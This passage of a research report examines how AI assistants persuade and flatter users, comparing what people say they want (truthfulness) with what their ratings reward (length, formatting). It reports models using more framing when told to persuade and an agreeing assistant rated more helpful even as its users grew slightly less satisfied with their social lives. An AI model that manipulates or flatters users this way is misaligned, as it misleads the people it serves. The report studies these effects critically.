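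The audit shows that the arguments in persuasion experiments differ from everyday ones. When told to persuade, the models used framing more often (up 18.4 percentage points) and invited users to reflect less often (down 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies). Assistants not told to persuade seem to leave users more room to disagree.

Encouragement also varied by subject, appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health compared with 19.6% overall. Users discussing mental health may badly want support and may also need to hear that a plan is bad.

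Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that chatbots persuade by the central route and humans by the peripheral one. The route depends on whether readers think about the statistics in a reply or are just impressed to see them. The audit had no human users, so it can't show how people read these replies or whether the replies changed anyone's beliefs.

### What people say they want

When people describe an ideal AI assistant, they ask for truthfulness more often than anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's answers to a question about how an AI should behave. The answers came from PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023 from English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers. The next most common wish, for a helpful and friendly assistant, came up in 23%, and 18% didn't want AI to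 be biased or to influence users' opinions.

People who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, others wanted every side of an issue so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness was suppressing. *PRISM-X* (2026) likewise separates wishes for factual accuracy from wishes for an AI that doesn't lie or that admits when it is uncertain. An assistant that gave the expert consensus on rent control might satisfy people who wanted consensus but seem biased to those who thought facts were being suppressed.

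A few people asked for agreement, more or less openly. One wanted responses in line with their religious views, and another wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways". People wrote only a few sentences, so they may have wanted things they didn't mention. For example, the other half of the participants presumably didn't want to hear falsehoods.

### Why wishes and ratings differ

Half of these people asked for truth, but their ratings depended noticeably on length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that PRISM participants gave to answers from 21 models. It compared answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts couldn't explain the results. Answers that were one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher out of 100. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings added about 1.9 points,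 while the same increase in language that refused a request or disclaimed ability lowered ratings by about 2.1 points.

People who sincerely want facts may still reward length, because they have to infer from the text whether an answer is true. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, but the link was weak, so it can't fully explain why people reward length.

In Chen and colleagues' study, people who said they cared more than others about a quality, such as creativity or factuality, gave higher ratings to models that other participants thought were strong on it. But what people said they cared about didn't predict how they responded to simple features of the text, such as how many numbers and names it contained. The study didn't measure whether the answers were true, so it can't show that people ignored the truth.

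Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. If a developer wants to know whether users would accept more criticism, asking them about a particular draft would probably reveal more than asking whether they value honesty.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 PRISM conversations for errors. Twelve had answers with factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one mistake. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Many of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, so a user who wanted the truth could easily have missed them. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda, which is harder to explain by unnoticed errors and looks more like a belief-consistency effect.

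Sometimes voters who care only about truth can't express that preference in a rating. If two answers about the four-day week cite the same invented trial, these voters have to choose on some other basis, such as clearer headings, and their votes then count in favour of that feature.

### Who votes, and does it help them?

Chatbot Arena's votes come from volunteers who enjoy comparing models, and they may ask about a made-up family quarrel to test a chatbot. Larger samples don't solve the problem of self-selection. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages, but everyone interviewed was a Claude user willing to talk to an AI interviewer. People who had given up on chatbots because of bad advice are probably missing.

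Researchers also can't tell from a vote why the user preferred an answer. A user who prefers the answer that defends their decision to skip work on Fridays may have found its reasons better, liked its sympathy, or wanted something to show their manager. Asking them would only partly help. The reasons PRISM participants gave matched their own perceptions of the chosen answer much more closely than they matched the features researchers could measure in it.

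To find out whether the advice helped, a developer would have to ask the user again after they had followed it and seen the consequences, perhaps including losing the job. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may partly do this. But in the three-week experiment on personal advice, people kept finding the agreeing assistant more helpful, while becoming slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. A developer who tracked only satisfaction with the assistant would have missed this effect and counted the agreeing assistant as a success.
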